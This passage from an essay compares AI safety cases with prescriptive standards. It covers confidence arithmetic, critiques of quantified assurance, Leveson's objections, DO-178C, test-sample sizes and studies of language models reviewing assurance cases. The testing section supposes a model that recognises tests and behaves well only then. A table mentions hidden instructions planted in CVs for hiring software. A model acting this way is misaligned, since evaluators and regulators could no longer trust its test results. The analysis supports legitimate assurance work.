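If the sub-claims are not independent, the reviewer can add up the doubts instead. Four doubts of 5% make at most 20%, so confidence is at least 80%. It is exactly 80% if no two sub-claims are ever false together, and 95% if the four are only ever false together.

In the cyber example, the doubts probably overlap, because the same team may choose the exercises and run the tests, under the same pressure to release the model. This overlap would put the figure somewhat above 81%. But the higher figure is not very reassuring, because the same pressure gives the reviewer a reason to doubt the four 95% figures.

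Rushby gives both rules and shows how quickly doubt grows in longer arguments. Ten sub-claims, each held with 99% confidence, give about 90% confidence overall under either rule. A hundred give 37% if they are independent and no assurance in the worst case. If confidence in just one of the ten drops from 99% to 50%, overall confidence falls to 46% if they are independent and 41% in the worst case.

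The remaining 19% in the cyber example is the probability that at least one sub-claim is false, not the probability of a serious attack, because the model might be harmless even if a sub-claim is false. Rushby makes a similar distinction for software, where the probability of failure is the probability that the software has a fault multiplied by the probability that it fails if it has one.

This distinction matters when a safety case has a numerical target. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million per year. Suppose the argument has a 19% chance of being wrong, and there is no such risk if it is right. The developer would still have to show that, if the argument is wrong, the chance of such an event is below about one in two million per year (10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.19). Scores on hacking exercises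 cannot show that a probability is that low. Goemans and colleagues did not set a numerical limit because they thought that linking test results to one would suggest more rigour than the methods have.

Aviation has a partial solution, according to Rushby's analysis. Regulators' initial confidence in the software, together with test flights, only has to justify the first months with a small fleet, not the whole life of an aircraft type. Each period without failures then supports a longer period with more aircraft. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group first. However, airlines know whether a flight landed safely, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not discover it for months and may never learn that the attacker used a particular model.

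### Attempts to calculate confidence

Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways of calculating confidence in a safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which represent how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which track uncertainty separately from belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

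Graydon and Holloway first looked for evidence that the techniques worked. Most of the inventors had provided only an example in which the result looked plausible. One technique had an experiment with 31 master's students, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the technique's parameters and to test it. Another had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments and the rest were neutral, but the survey did not measure the technique's accuracy.

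They then tried to reproduce each published example and changed some of the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They kept the inventors' weights and rules where possible, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the other three had no reproducible example, and the third had an example unsuitable for this kind of test.

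One of their test arguments covered 21 hazards. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence, the calculated support for the overall safety claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable. Good evidence about the other hazards masked the bad evidence, even though a single uncontrolled hazard can cause an accident.

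Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence had not changed, but the score fell from 0.77 to 0.08 and the argument became unacceptable. In a test of a different technique, they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service without much stronger evidence that the techniques work. They objected to how the techniques applied probability theory and to the lack of trustworthy figures for the calculations, not to the theory itself. They also warned that a precise number could make people trust an assessment more than it deserves.

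Simple multiplication avoids the first of these failures, since one sub-claim at 5% limits the whole argument to 5%. But the result still depends on how the developer divides up the argument. If a reviewer splits each of the four cyber sub-claims in two and still assigns 95% to each, the result is 66% instead of 81% for the same model and the same tests. The 81% is therefore a useful warning that several fairly strong steps can make a much weaker argument, but it doesn't measure how strong the argument is.

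Rushby is more sympathetic to probabilistic methods, but he too sees their value mainly in exploring which evidence makes a difference. He proposes to confine uncertainty to the lowest level of the argument, where reviewers judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a sub-claim. Every step above that should be strictly logical, so that each claim must be true if its sub-claims are. In the cyber example, the developer would have to state as a sub-claim that its list of scenarios was good enough, and defend it, rather than just assume it. Rushby admits that it is not yet clear whether this approach is feasible for real systems.

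### The dispute over method

Some safety engineers think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases are written after development to justify release. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing too dangerous and concludes that it is safe to deploy. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept this. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the evidence.

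In established practice, engineers start by identifying hazards. They eliminate those they can and make the others less likely or less harmful. In Britain, they are expected to continue until reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Someone responsible for the system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The engineers record all this in a hazard log and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service.

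Feakins and colleagues illustrate this with the hazard that a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model learns about such weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds another safeguard because this training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. A developer applying this method to cyberattacks would ask before training which data and methods were likely to produce hacking skills, and whether the developer could leave them out.

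They also criticise the cyber template because its sub-claim about novel attacks has evidence but no argument. The objection is fair, because plans for monitoring and withdrawal show that the developer intends to respond to new attacks, but not that the risk from them is acceptable. The template also needs to argue that the developer would respond before serious harm occurred, which one of its own defeaters gives reason to doubt.

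Buhl and colleagues, among the researchers they criticise, had already accepted in 2024 the general principle that a safety case should be a living document. They wrote that a developer should sketch the argument during development and use it to choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data. After release, the developer should check whether the safeguards work as well as it claimed in the case, and update the case regularly or when something important changes, for example if someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

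*Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help show decision-makers that AI is safe and support AI companies' commitments to governments. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an accompanying post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example of their use during development. A team deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing from a bank could consult a safety case that develops along with the model. The post also says that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

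Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that both papers discuss development, but think they do so too briefly. They also object to Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at others.

The two sides therefore agree that safety cases should cover a system's whole life, and disagree mainly about whether AI researchers are doing this. The cyber template supports the critics, because Goemans and colleagues designed it for decisions about deployment and most of its evidence comes from tests of a finished model. This matters less for an inability argument than for others, because a model that cannot help attackers poses no risk of that kind, however its developer trained it. If a model does have dangerous skills, the developer has to explain why it will not use them, and the model's training is an important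 part of that explanation.

The comparison with aircraft also has limits. Engineers can often calculate how a design change will affect the strength of a wing, but AI developers do not understand their models well enough to predict the effects of training in the same way. They therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model than aircraft engineers do, but this is not a reason to leave out evidence from development.

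Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases should become standards. Clymer and colleagues recommend this where appropriate, because fixed standards are more objective and make it easier to hold developers accountable. Feakins and colleagues object that standards are rigid, while safety cases are supposed to change with the system. Other assurance specialists see more room to combine the two. Rushby worries that a safety case for a single system will get too few independent reviews, and recommends that developers adapt templates that many experts have already examined.

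The dispute also affects how much AI developers can learn from the record of older industries. Supporters of AI safety cases often point out that nuclear power and aviation already use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason to use them for AI only if developers also adopt the methods behind them. Accidents fell after the British offshore reform, which made operators responsible for understanding their own hazards. That fall gives little evidence of what would happen if a company only wrote up its test results as an argument shortly before release.

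## What each approach can miss in principle

A regulator who accepts a standard relies on a committee to have foreseen the important hazards, while one who accepts a safety case relies on the developer to have looked for them. The two approaches lead to different mistakes, and the table lists the main ones with hypothetical AI examples.

| Approach | What can go wrong | Why | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
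| Standards | Unforeseen hazards | The committee can only write down hazards that someone has thought of | Applicants hide instructions to the software in their CVs, and the standard requires no test for this |
| Standards | Good documents, dangerous product | Auditors check records and procedures more easily than behaviour | A company follows its procedure for bias testing, but its software still marks down mothers |
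| Standards | Harm from interaction or from uses outside the scope | The standard covers one product and its intended use | An employer adds a chatbot that shortens CVs. It cuts the explanation for a career break, and the job-sorting software then penalises the gap |
| Standards | Tests that companies optimise for, or that go out of date | Everyone knows the test in advance, and revising it takes time | A developer tunes a skin cancer app to a published set of photos, and the app does worse on photos from newer phones |
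| Standards | One error in every product | All companies follow the same text | The standard requires a comparison of men with women but not of mothers with other women, so no company makes one |
| Safety cases | Confirmation bias | Developers look for evidence that their system is safe | A developer takes a low score on hacking exercises as proof of inability and does not try better prompts |
| Safety cases | Omitted hazards | The developer draws up its own list | A case on cyberattacks covers flaws in software but not tricking staff into revealing passwords |
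| Safety cases | Weak inferences | Sound evidence may not support the claim above it | A model fails difficult exercises, and the developer concludes that it could not attack a hospital with outdated software |
| Safety cases | Reviewers who know less than the developer | The developer built the system and chose the method of argument | A regulator cannot tell whether the testers brought out the model's full ability |
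| Safety cases | Results that nobody can compare | Each developer chooses its own claims, tests and thresholds | Two developers report scores of 20% and 35% on different exercises |
| Safety cases | Outdated cases | The system changes and the case does not | A developer lets its model browse the web but keeps the old case |
| Both | Limits of testing | Tests cannot show very low failure rates, and may not resemble real use | A model passes 3,000 tests but fails once in 10,000 tasks, and people give it millions |

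### Vague standards and shared errors

Standards began when investigators found out what had caused accidents and engineers wrote down practices to prevent a repeat. Rushby considers this approach effective when people apply it diligently, as with building codes. But it does not anticipate new kinds of failure, which matter more as systems become less like earlier ones.

A standard can also cover every component of a system and still miss a hazard. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, distinguishes accidents in which a component fails from accidents in which working components interact badly. One of her examples is an analysis of a new American missile defence system. The analysts found so many ways the system could launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios,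 every component worked as intended.

Leveson was describing the success of her own method, but aviation has a similar problem. Rushby observed that no serious aircraft incident had come from faulty software. However, some incidents had come from faulty requirements, which the software then carried out. DO-178C, the software guidelines, does not cover those requirements.

A committee that writes standards for all AI systems also has to decide how specific to be. Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that this requirement means little until someone specifies what must remain stable and under which changes. The paper compares two systems that use similar neural networks to detect disease in images but were tested against different changes. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides and was tested on images that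 researchers had manipulated to mislead it. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays and was trained on images from a Chinese hospital, then tested on American ones.

Testing a tuberculosis system on manipulated images and testing it on patients in another country could both count as robustness tests, but passing one is little evidence that the system would pass the other. If a standard didn't specify which test to use, the system's maker could choose the manipulated images and never learn that the system worked badly on patients abroad. Tamponi and colleagues call this kind of result superficial compliance.

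More specific standards would leave less room for this, but they would become outdated sooner. Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Like Bisconti and Galisai, they want sector-specific standards alongside the general ones. They also propose a repository where companies could suggest new methods between official updates. These suggestions would only be informative, so a company would probably gain no presumption of conformity by using a newer, better test, and would have a legal reason to keep using the old one.

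The term "accuracy" leaves similar choices open. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what score is good enough. It discusses an app that claimed to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 200 out of 100,000 users had melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would be right for 99.8% of users and miss all 200 cases.

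The maker could instead report the share of melanomas that the app finds, but an app that flags every mole would get a perfect score. The maker also has to count false alarms and decide how many are acceptable for each cancer found. It then has to choose test images, and a set with enough women and enough dark-skinned people may still include too few dark-skinned women to reveal a failure in that group. An app that replaces check-ups by a dermatologist also has to meet a higher threshold than one that supplements visits to a family doctor.

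Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness to focus on procedure and leave these judgements to providers. An inspector could then find complete documentation for an app that misses too many cancers. The AI Act does require providers to justify their metrics in the technical documentation. This justification is a small piece of a safety case within a system of standards, but it helps only if the authority can criticise it.

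When a standard is specific, an error in it spreads to everyone who follows it. Suppose 20 companies each have a 5% chance of overlooking a hazard. If they work independently, on average one of them will overlook it. If all 20 rely on a committee that also has a 5% chance of overlooking it, the average is still one, but there is a 95% chance that none of them overlooks it and a 5% chance that they all do. An expert committee is probably more careful than a single company, and it can correct the error for everyone at once. But if the hazard is that hiring tools unfairly reject some applicants, an applicant rejected by one employer's tool will be rejected by every other employer's tool until the committee corrects the standard.

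Existing standards have weak points of this kind. One contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, sets weak requirements for accepting older software as "proven in use". Every company that relies on this clause can make the same poor argument and still comply.

### Leveson's objections to safety cases

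After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. Leveson, who advised the US presidential commission on the spill, argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on the same mailing list.

Leveson's first objection is confirmation bias: people who set out to show that a system is safe can always find evidence for it, even if the system is unsafe. Reviewers are prone to the same bias when they read the finished argument. She therefore thinks that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience, and hazard analysis that looks for ways the system could cause harm.

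She also doubts that regulators can have the necessary expertise, because applicants may use any method of argument. A European regulator told her that his industry's systems had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted calculations of the probability of failure instead. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

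Leveson's third objection is that a safety case regime needs many inspectors. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or about one for every 58. She expected that a safety case regime with so few inspectors would leave the industry without adequate oversight.

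Supporters of safety cases accept some of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) call confirmation bias a credible criticism, but they reject the premise that developers produce safety cases only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

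The most direct reply is *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, by a former offshore regulator who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime. Wilkinson argues that regulators remedy confirmation bias by challenging safety cases rigorously, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this. He says that mature regimes already follow most of her recommendations, and he disputes her claim about offshore accident rates. He also points out that prescriptive rules have the same problem of proof, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

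Wilkinson's reply is convincing for countries with enough skilled inspectors. In countries without them, nobody can challenge the case properly, so Leveson's second and third objections make the first one more serious. For frontier models, finding enough inspectors may be less of a problem than finding inspectors with the right expertise, because only a few companies develop such models and they employ many of the people who understand them best.

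Other engineers questioned whether standards avoid confirmation bias. In the 2014 thread, Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, asked why the people who check civil aircraft against prescriptive rules did not suffer from it too. Another participant argued that a developer can select the facts it presents under any regime. The critic of IEC 61508 knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment under both systems.

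These replies show that standards can reduce the bias but do not remove it. A developer cannot choose only the tests that its product does well on if a standard fixes the tests and the pass marks. Much of this advantage disappears when the standard leaves those choices to the developer, as the AI standards may do for robustness and accuracy.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that current practice suffers from confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases written as paperwork. He tries to reduce the bias by changing how developers write the case. In his method, the developer proposes how to support a claim, then looks for defeaters before breaking the claim down further. Independent reviewers then examine the case, possibly several times during development, and the developer considers whether to update it whenever the system or its use changes.

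His example is an insulin pump with three hazards: blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. An author who pauses at this level can ask whether three hazards are enough before spending months on evidence about them. The method therefore addresses omitted hazards and weak inferences as well as bias. However, the developer's own staff still raise most of the challenges. Rushby notes that motivated outsiders are good at criticising other people's arguments, but that no test can show whether a list of doubts is complete.

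### The argument for domain-specific prescription

Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), a group of software engineers mostly at McMaster University in Canada, also prefer prescription, but for a different reason. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, they argue that software regulators should work more like regulators in older branches of engineering, who use detailed standards for one kind of product, with measurable requirements and often a required method of analysis. For example, the Canadian code for concrete buildings requires the concrete in thin shells to have a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can measure this without assessing anyone's argument.

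The group objects to general process standards as much as to safety cases. It argues that regulators check processes mainly because they do not know how to measure software. *On Software Certification*, by Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, contrasts this with the certification of baby walkers, which requires precisely defined tests with measurable results. By this criterion, a process standard such as EN 18286 would be a poor basis for judging recruitment software.

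Maibaum and colleagues object that safety cases make it hard for regulators to learn from one product to the next. Engineers distinguish normal design, which uses established methods, from radical design, which lacks some of them, for example because the technology is untried. If every product comes with its own kind of argument and evidence, regulators have to treat them all as radical designs. They cannot build expertise by comparing similar cases, and their decisions become unpredictable. Maibaum and colleagues doubt that regulators could cope with hundreds of one-off cases. Templates might help, but probably not enough.

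They also worry that safety cases let the software industry put off developing normal design. They like safety cases as a way to structure an argument, but want prescriptive methods for producing the evidence.

Supporters of safety cases usually answer that prescriptive rules lag behind technology, discourage innovation and make safety seem like the regulator's responsibility. Maibaum and colleagues find this unconvincing, because engineers update their codes often and remain responsible for their work. They also find it strange for supporters of safety cases to put creativity before safety.

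Wilkinson has a better answer, although he directed it at Leveson, who had cited American nuclear submarines as a success for prescription. He replied that one organisation runs that fleet and it has only a few classes of boat. Offshore installations vary widely in design and many companies run them, so no single set of detailed rules would fit. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, thinks it sensible to combine compliance with argument, because there is no consensus on which standards work, but they contain experience that developers would ignore if they relied only on argument.

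The main difficulty for the McMaster group is that prescription requires knowledge. The group acknowledges that engineers can prescribe because they have theory and empirical evidence, whereas most software standards are based on anecdotes and there are few accepted measures of software quality. Its argument is therefore strongest for AI products that many companies make for the same purpose, such as melanoma apps, where a regulator could collect results and eventually set thresholds. It is weaker for frontier models, because nobody yet knows which measurements would serve the purpose that concrete strength serves in construction.

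### How many tests are enough

Both approaches rely on tests, and arithmetic limits what tests can establish. Suppose that a model fails a share *p* of its tasks, and that a tester picks *n* tasks at random from those it will meet in real use. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes them all is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a model with this failure rate would pass every test only 5% of the time. This means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

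*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So:

*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Under the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one task in a thousand. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes about three million tasks without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails once.

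The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of one in a million or higher would pass all three million tests at most 5% of the time, not that the model has a 95% chance of being safe.

Three million tests may be practical if a computer can run and score each one in seconds, but not if each takes hours or needs an expert to judge the result. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a model that performs 100 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day.

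The rule also depends on the tests being representative and independent. Three million rewordings of 1,000 questions may reveal little more than the original questions do. If the developer changes the model, the earlier results may no longer apply. Attackers are a further problem because they search for the one input in a million that works rather than picking inputs at random.

The calculation breaks down if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose that it recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but fails at its normal rate in the rest. Three million passed tests then provide only as much evidence as 300,000, so the tester can claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises a share *d* of the tests, the upper limit on its failure rate becomes:

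3 ÷ (*n* × (1 − *d*))

As *d* approaches 1, the tests provide less evidence about how the model behaves in real use. If the model recognises every test, running more does not help. The tester also does not know *d*. Some developers measure how often their models seem to suspect they are being tested, but a model could recognise a test without showing it.

A model can more easily recognise tests from a published standard, because descriptions of them can end up in its training data. In a safety case, the developer can treat test recognition as a defeater (a reason the safety argument might fail) and offer other evidence, such as limits on what the model can access.

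Other evidence can also reduce the number of tests required. In Rushby's analysis of aircraft software, reviewers who are more than 90% confident that the software has no faults need a failure-free record only about a tenth as long as the total period they want to predict. But nobody can have that confidence in today's language models, which still make mistakes.

### Rules in advance or judgement afterwards

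The economics of law offers another way to compare the two approaches. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow asked when lawmakers should decide in advance what the law requires and when they should leave that decision until later. He uses "standard" in nearly the opposite sense from "harmonised standard". A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule in his terms, because drivers know its content before they set out. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

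A detailed harmonised standard is a rule in Kaplow's sense. The AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate" level of accuracy is a standard in his sense. A broad goal for reviewing safety cases is also a standard in that sense, because the regulator decides case by case what the law requires.

Rules take more effort to write than open-ended requirements, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. But open-ended requirements are harder to use, because companies have to predict what the authority will accept and the authority has to think through every case. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how often the same question comes up. If it comes up often, answering it once in a rule takes less effort overall.

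Suppose that a detailed set of tests costs €5 million to write and saves companies and regulators €50,000 each time they use it. The tests pay for themselves after 100 uses. If 1,000 recruitment tools come to market while the tests are current, writing them is clearly worthwhile. If 15 frontier developers each release two models a year, the tests take more than three years to break even. If they go out of date after two years, they save only €3 million and never pay for themselves.

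Under Kaplow's theory, case-by-case judgement therefore suits systems that are few, novel and fast-changing. When there are few systems, the work of making a rule is spread over fewer decisions. Novelty makes the right rule harder to find, and rapid change shortens its useful life. Detailed standards, by contrast, suit common products whose hazards are stable and well understood.

A safety case differs from Kaplow's "standard" in its timing. A court applies a speed law after the driving, whereas a regulator can review a safety case after the developer builds a model but before releasing it. This matters for irreversible harm, because a later penalty would come too late. Early review costs more, because the regulator has to examine every system, including the many that would never have caused harm.

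Judgements can also turn into rules. Kaplow observed that a court decision that sets a precedent can work like a rule in later cases. A regulator that has reviewed several safety cases could likewise set rules for the parts that recur, such as how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, and leave the rest open. This would give regulators some of the shared experience that the McMaster group wants. This approach may suit much of Europe less well. *Objective vs Prescriptive Standards for Certification of Software Intensive Systems* (2011) warns that goal-based certification may fit poorly with product liability law in countries that rely more on legal codes than on case law.

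## Comparative studies, experiments and interviews

Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid (2013) came close to a direct comparison of the two approaches. In *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification*, they worked out how a developer could justify the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes either with a safety case or by following DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines. They compared the results on clarity, rationale, ease of review, predictability and effort.

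The safety case did best on rationale, because it explained how the evidence showed that the software was safe. The researchers saw safety cases and standards as complementary, and thought that an explicit argument would help even a developer who follows a standard.

This is weak evidence. The comparison covered one system, and the people who judged it were not neutral, since Kelly and McDermid did some of the founding research on safety cases. A worked example cannot measure predictability or effort, because these depend on what regulators ask for and how long companies take to provide it. It also cannot show which approach would have caught more faults in practice.

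Brakes may also be a poor test. Two of the four researchers later worked with Rob Alexander on a paper about how to evaluate safety cases. In it, Habli and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis that a more rigorous argument would have very little effect on the safety of braking software in a piloted airliner, but would reduce incidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If the hypothesis is right, safety cases help most with unfamiliar systems, as Kaplow's theory also implies.

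### The argument behind DO-178C

DO-178C is hard to compare with a safety case until someone reconstructs the reasons behind its requirements. Holloway and Graydon (2018) did this at NASA for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Explicate ’78*. They set out the guidelines' implicit argument in a set of diagrams, staying close to the text and guessing as little as possible.

The guidelines sort software into five levels by the worst effect that its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophe, and level E software has no objectives to meet. The main argument at level D is that a program meets the requirements for the aircraft system if developers correctly turn those requirements into more detailed software requirements, and then correctly turn those into the program. A supporting argument about planning, testing, record-keeping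 and quality assurance gives reasons to believe that they did both correctly.

The argument behind DO-178C draws a conclusion about safety from premises that are all about correctness. Holloway and Graydon explain that this inference is valid in aviation only because a separate safety process checks that the system requirements include everything needed for safety. That process also assigns the software's level. If it assigns level D to software that could crash an aircraft, the developer can follow DO-178C perfectly and still miss critical errors.

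They warn that DO-178C alone would be a poor choice for industries in which software developers write their own requirements, as the company with the job-sorting software does. That company could prove that its program does exactly what its designers intended, even if they had chosen to penalise career breaks without considering the effect on mothers.

When the committee that revised the guidelines tried to write a full rationale, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary. They agreed much less about why, and even less about why an objective applied at one level and not another. In their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon found no reason in the text for some objectives, so they simply wrote in their diagrams that meeting those objectives is enough.

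A practice can work even if experts disagree about why, but the disagreement becomes a problem when technology changes. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a paper on how to assess software standards, Graydon and Holloway point out that a seemingly harmless change in practice could disrupt whatever has been keeping people safe. A committee that adapts old software rules to AI may drop the rule that mattered or keep one that no longer does anything.

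The reconstruction also raises doubts about whether standards are more predictable than safety cases, as they are supposed to be. For example, a developer's documents should be complete under DO-178C, but no objective directly requires the developer to show that its software requirements are complete. Assessors may differ in whether they ask for proof. Holloway and Graydon think this could explain some of the variation companies report in the effort needed to gain approval.

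Holloway and Graydon found the overall argument reasonable but could not judge its details in the abstract. For example, whether three checks on the software requirements are enough at level D depends on what the documents for a particular product contain. They think this supports the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of specific products. So even under a detailed standard, someone has to judge the individual system.

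Several reviewers, including a former FAA chief scientist for software, checked that the diagrams matched the guidelines. This makes the study good evidence about what DO-178C assumes, but Holloway and Graydon did not try to measure whether the guidelines make aircraft safer.

### Whether reviewers find the flaws

Reviewers can check a written argument for flaws, but they may not do so. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease (2006) classify fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. They based the classification on fallacies they found in real safety arguments and on general work on fallacies. Written safety arguments can therefore contain bad reasoning, though outsiders could find these fallacies only because the arguments were written down.

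An experiment could test whether a structured argument helps reviewers find flaws in the evidence for a system. Researchers could plant flaws in the evidence, give one group of reviewers a safety case and another the same evidence without an argument, and count the flaws each group finds. Habli and colleagues list a lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to evaluating safety cases.

Graydon and Holloway explain why such experiments are difficult. Students are easy to recruit but may not perform like professionals, and professionals have little time to spare. Few volunteers would spend long enough to write a full-scale safety argument. Researchers therefore have to use small examples, and sceptics can object that the results do not apply to real systems.

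Language models could take over some of the work of finding defeaters, which is slow by hand and depends on the analyst's experience and creativity. *CoDefeater* (2024) reports promising results from using them this way, but presents them as assistants to human analysts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) concludes that such methods still cover a limited range of defeaters and rely on human judgement.

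In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four whole published assurance cases: two for driving software, one for a pain-relief pump and one for a messaging server. The models checked whether each argument was understandable, followed the rules of the notation, contained enough detail and withstood criticism. The study used three kinds of prompt with five runs each, producing 960 reviews.

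The study has no accuracy figures because no public answer key listed the flaws in each case. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when given step-by-step instructions and an example. With only a basic prompt it averaged 2.92, and GPT-4o, the weakest model, averaged 3.59.

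These averages combine tasks with different scores. With instructions and an example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 for usefulness when it checked whether the argument followed the rules of the notation, and 3.0 when it looked for weaknesses in the argument, which matters more for safety. The models also often reported problems with supporting documents they had not been given, which would waste the time of a developer who had those documents.

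In the pump example, the safety case included a claim that the pump prevents overdoses, without supporting evidence, and DeepSeek-R1 detected the omission. Two different claims in the case had the same label by mistake. Gemini correctly flagged the first as lacking evidence but wrongly flagged the second as well. A regulator relying on Gemini would still have had to check both claims.

The models also disagreed with one another about how good each case was. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce. Nine of their twelve results were below zero, and the highest was 0.15. When the models disagreed, at most one of them can have been right, and there was no answer key to show which.

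All four models came out between May 2024 and May 2025, and much stronger ones are now available, so the ratings probably understate what language models can do. Researchers would still need a way to check a better model's reviews. They could plant known flaws in safety cases and see whether the model finds them, then use the same cases in an experiment with human reviewers.

### What practitioners say

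Cheng and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* The interviewees generally found safety cases useful for explaining safety arguments and for managing safety issues among people from different disciplines. Their main difficulties were poor software tools, a weak connection between the safety case and the rest of development, and a shortage of experienced staff.

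The second of these difficulties supports the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that developers write safety cases separately from engineering work. The interviews suggest that established industries have this problem too, although nine interviewees are too few to show how common it is.

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 practitioners how they decide whether to believe a case. The most common methods were having colleagues or others review the case, searching for defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. The participants preferred such methods to numerical ones, which is consistent with Graydon and Holloway's finding that calculated confidence scores can be badly misleading.

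The participants also said they don't assess confidence more thoroughly because the methods take extra work, come with too little guidance, and produce results that people interpret differently. Some also doubted whether the methods could be trusted. Checklists are notable because someone who uses one to judge a safety case is relying on a kind of standard.

Even a search for defeaters can be interpreted in different ways. Suppose one developer raises ten doubts about its own case and answers them all, while another raises none. Diemert and colleagues describe two views on how to compare them. On one view, answering a doubt only restores the confidence that the argument had before the doubt was raised. On the other, the first developer's case deserves more confidence because the developer found and resolved problems. The second view seems more natural, but a developer could exploit it by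 raising doubts that are easy to answer.

NASA also published a broader study of safety cases, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017). Habli and colleagues summarise seven claims that it drew from interviews and earlier publications. These include supporters' claims that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, make responsibilities clearer and offer an efficient route to certification.

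These claims are mostly too general to test, and the interviews behind them record what people think of their own work. Someone who has spent a year on a safety case has a motive to believe it was worthwhile. The samples are also selective. Diemert and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and required experience with real assurance cases. Interviews like these are good evidence about difficulties, which participants have little reason to invent, but weaker evidence about benefits.

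### A trial self-certification

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes how a team in Austria tried to certify its own AI system, which recognises emotions in faces, without waiting for harmonised standards. The original software was part of an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. The team first rebuilt the model because nobody was maintaining the old version.

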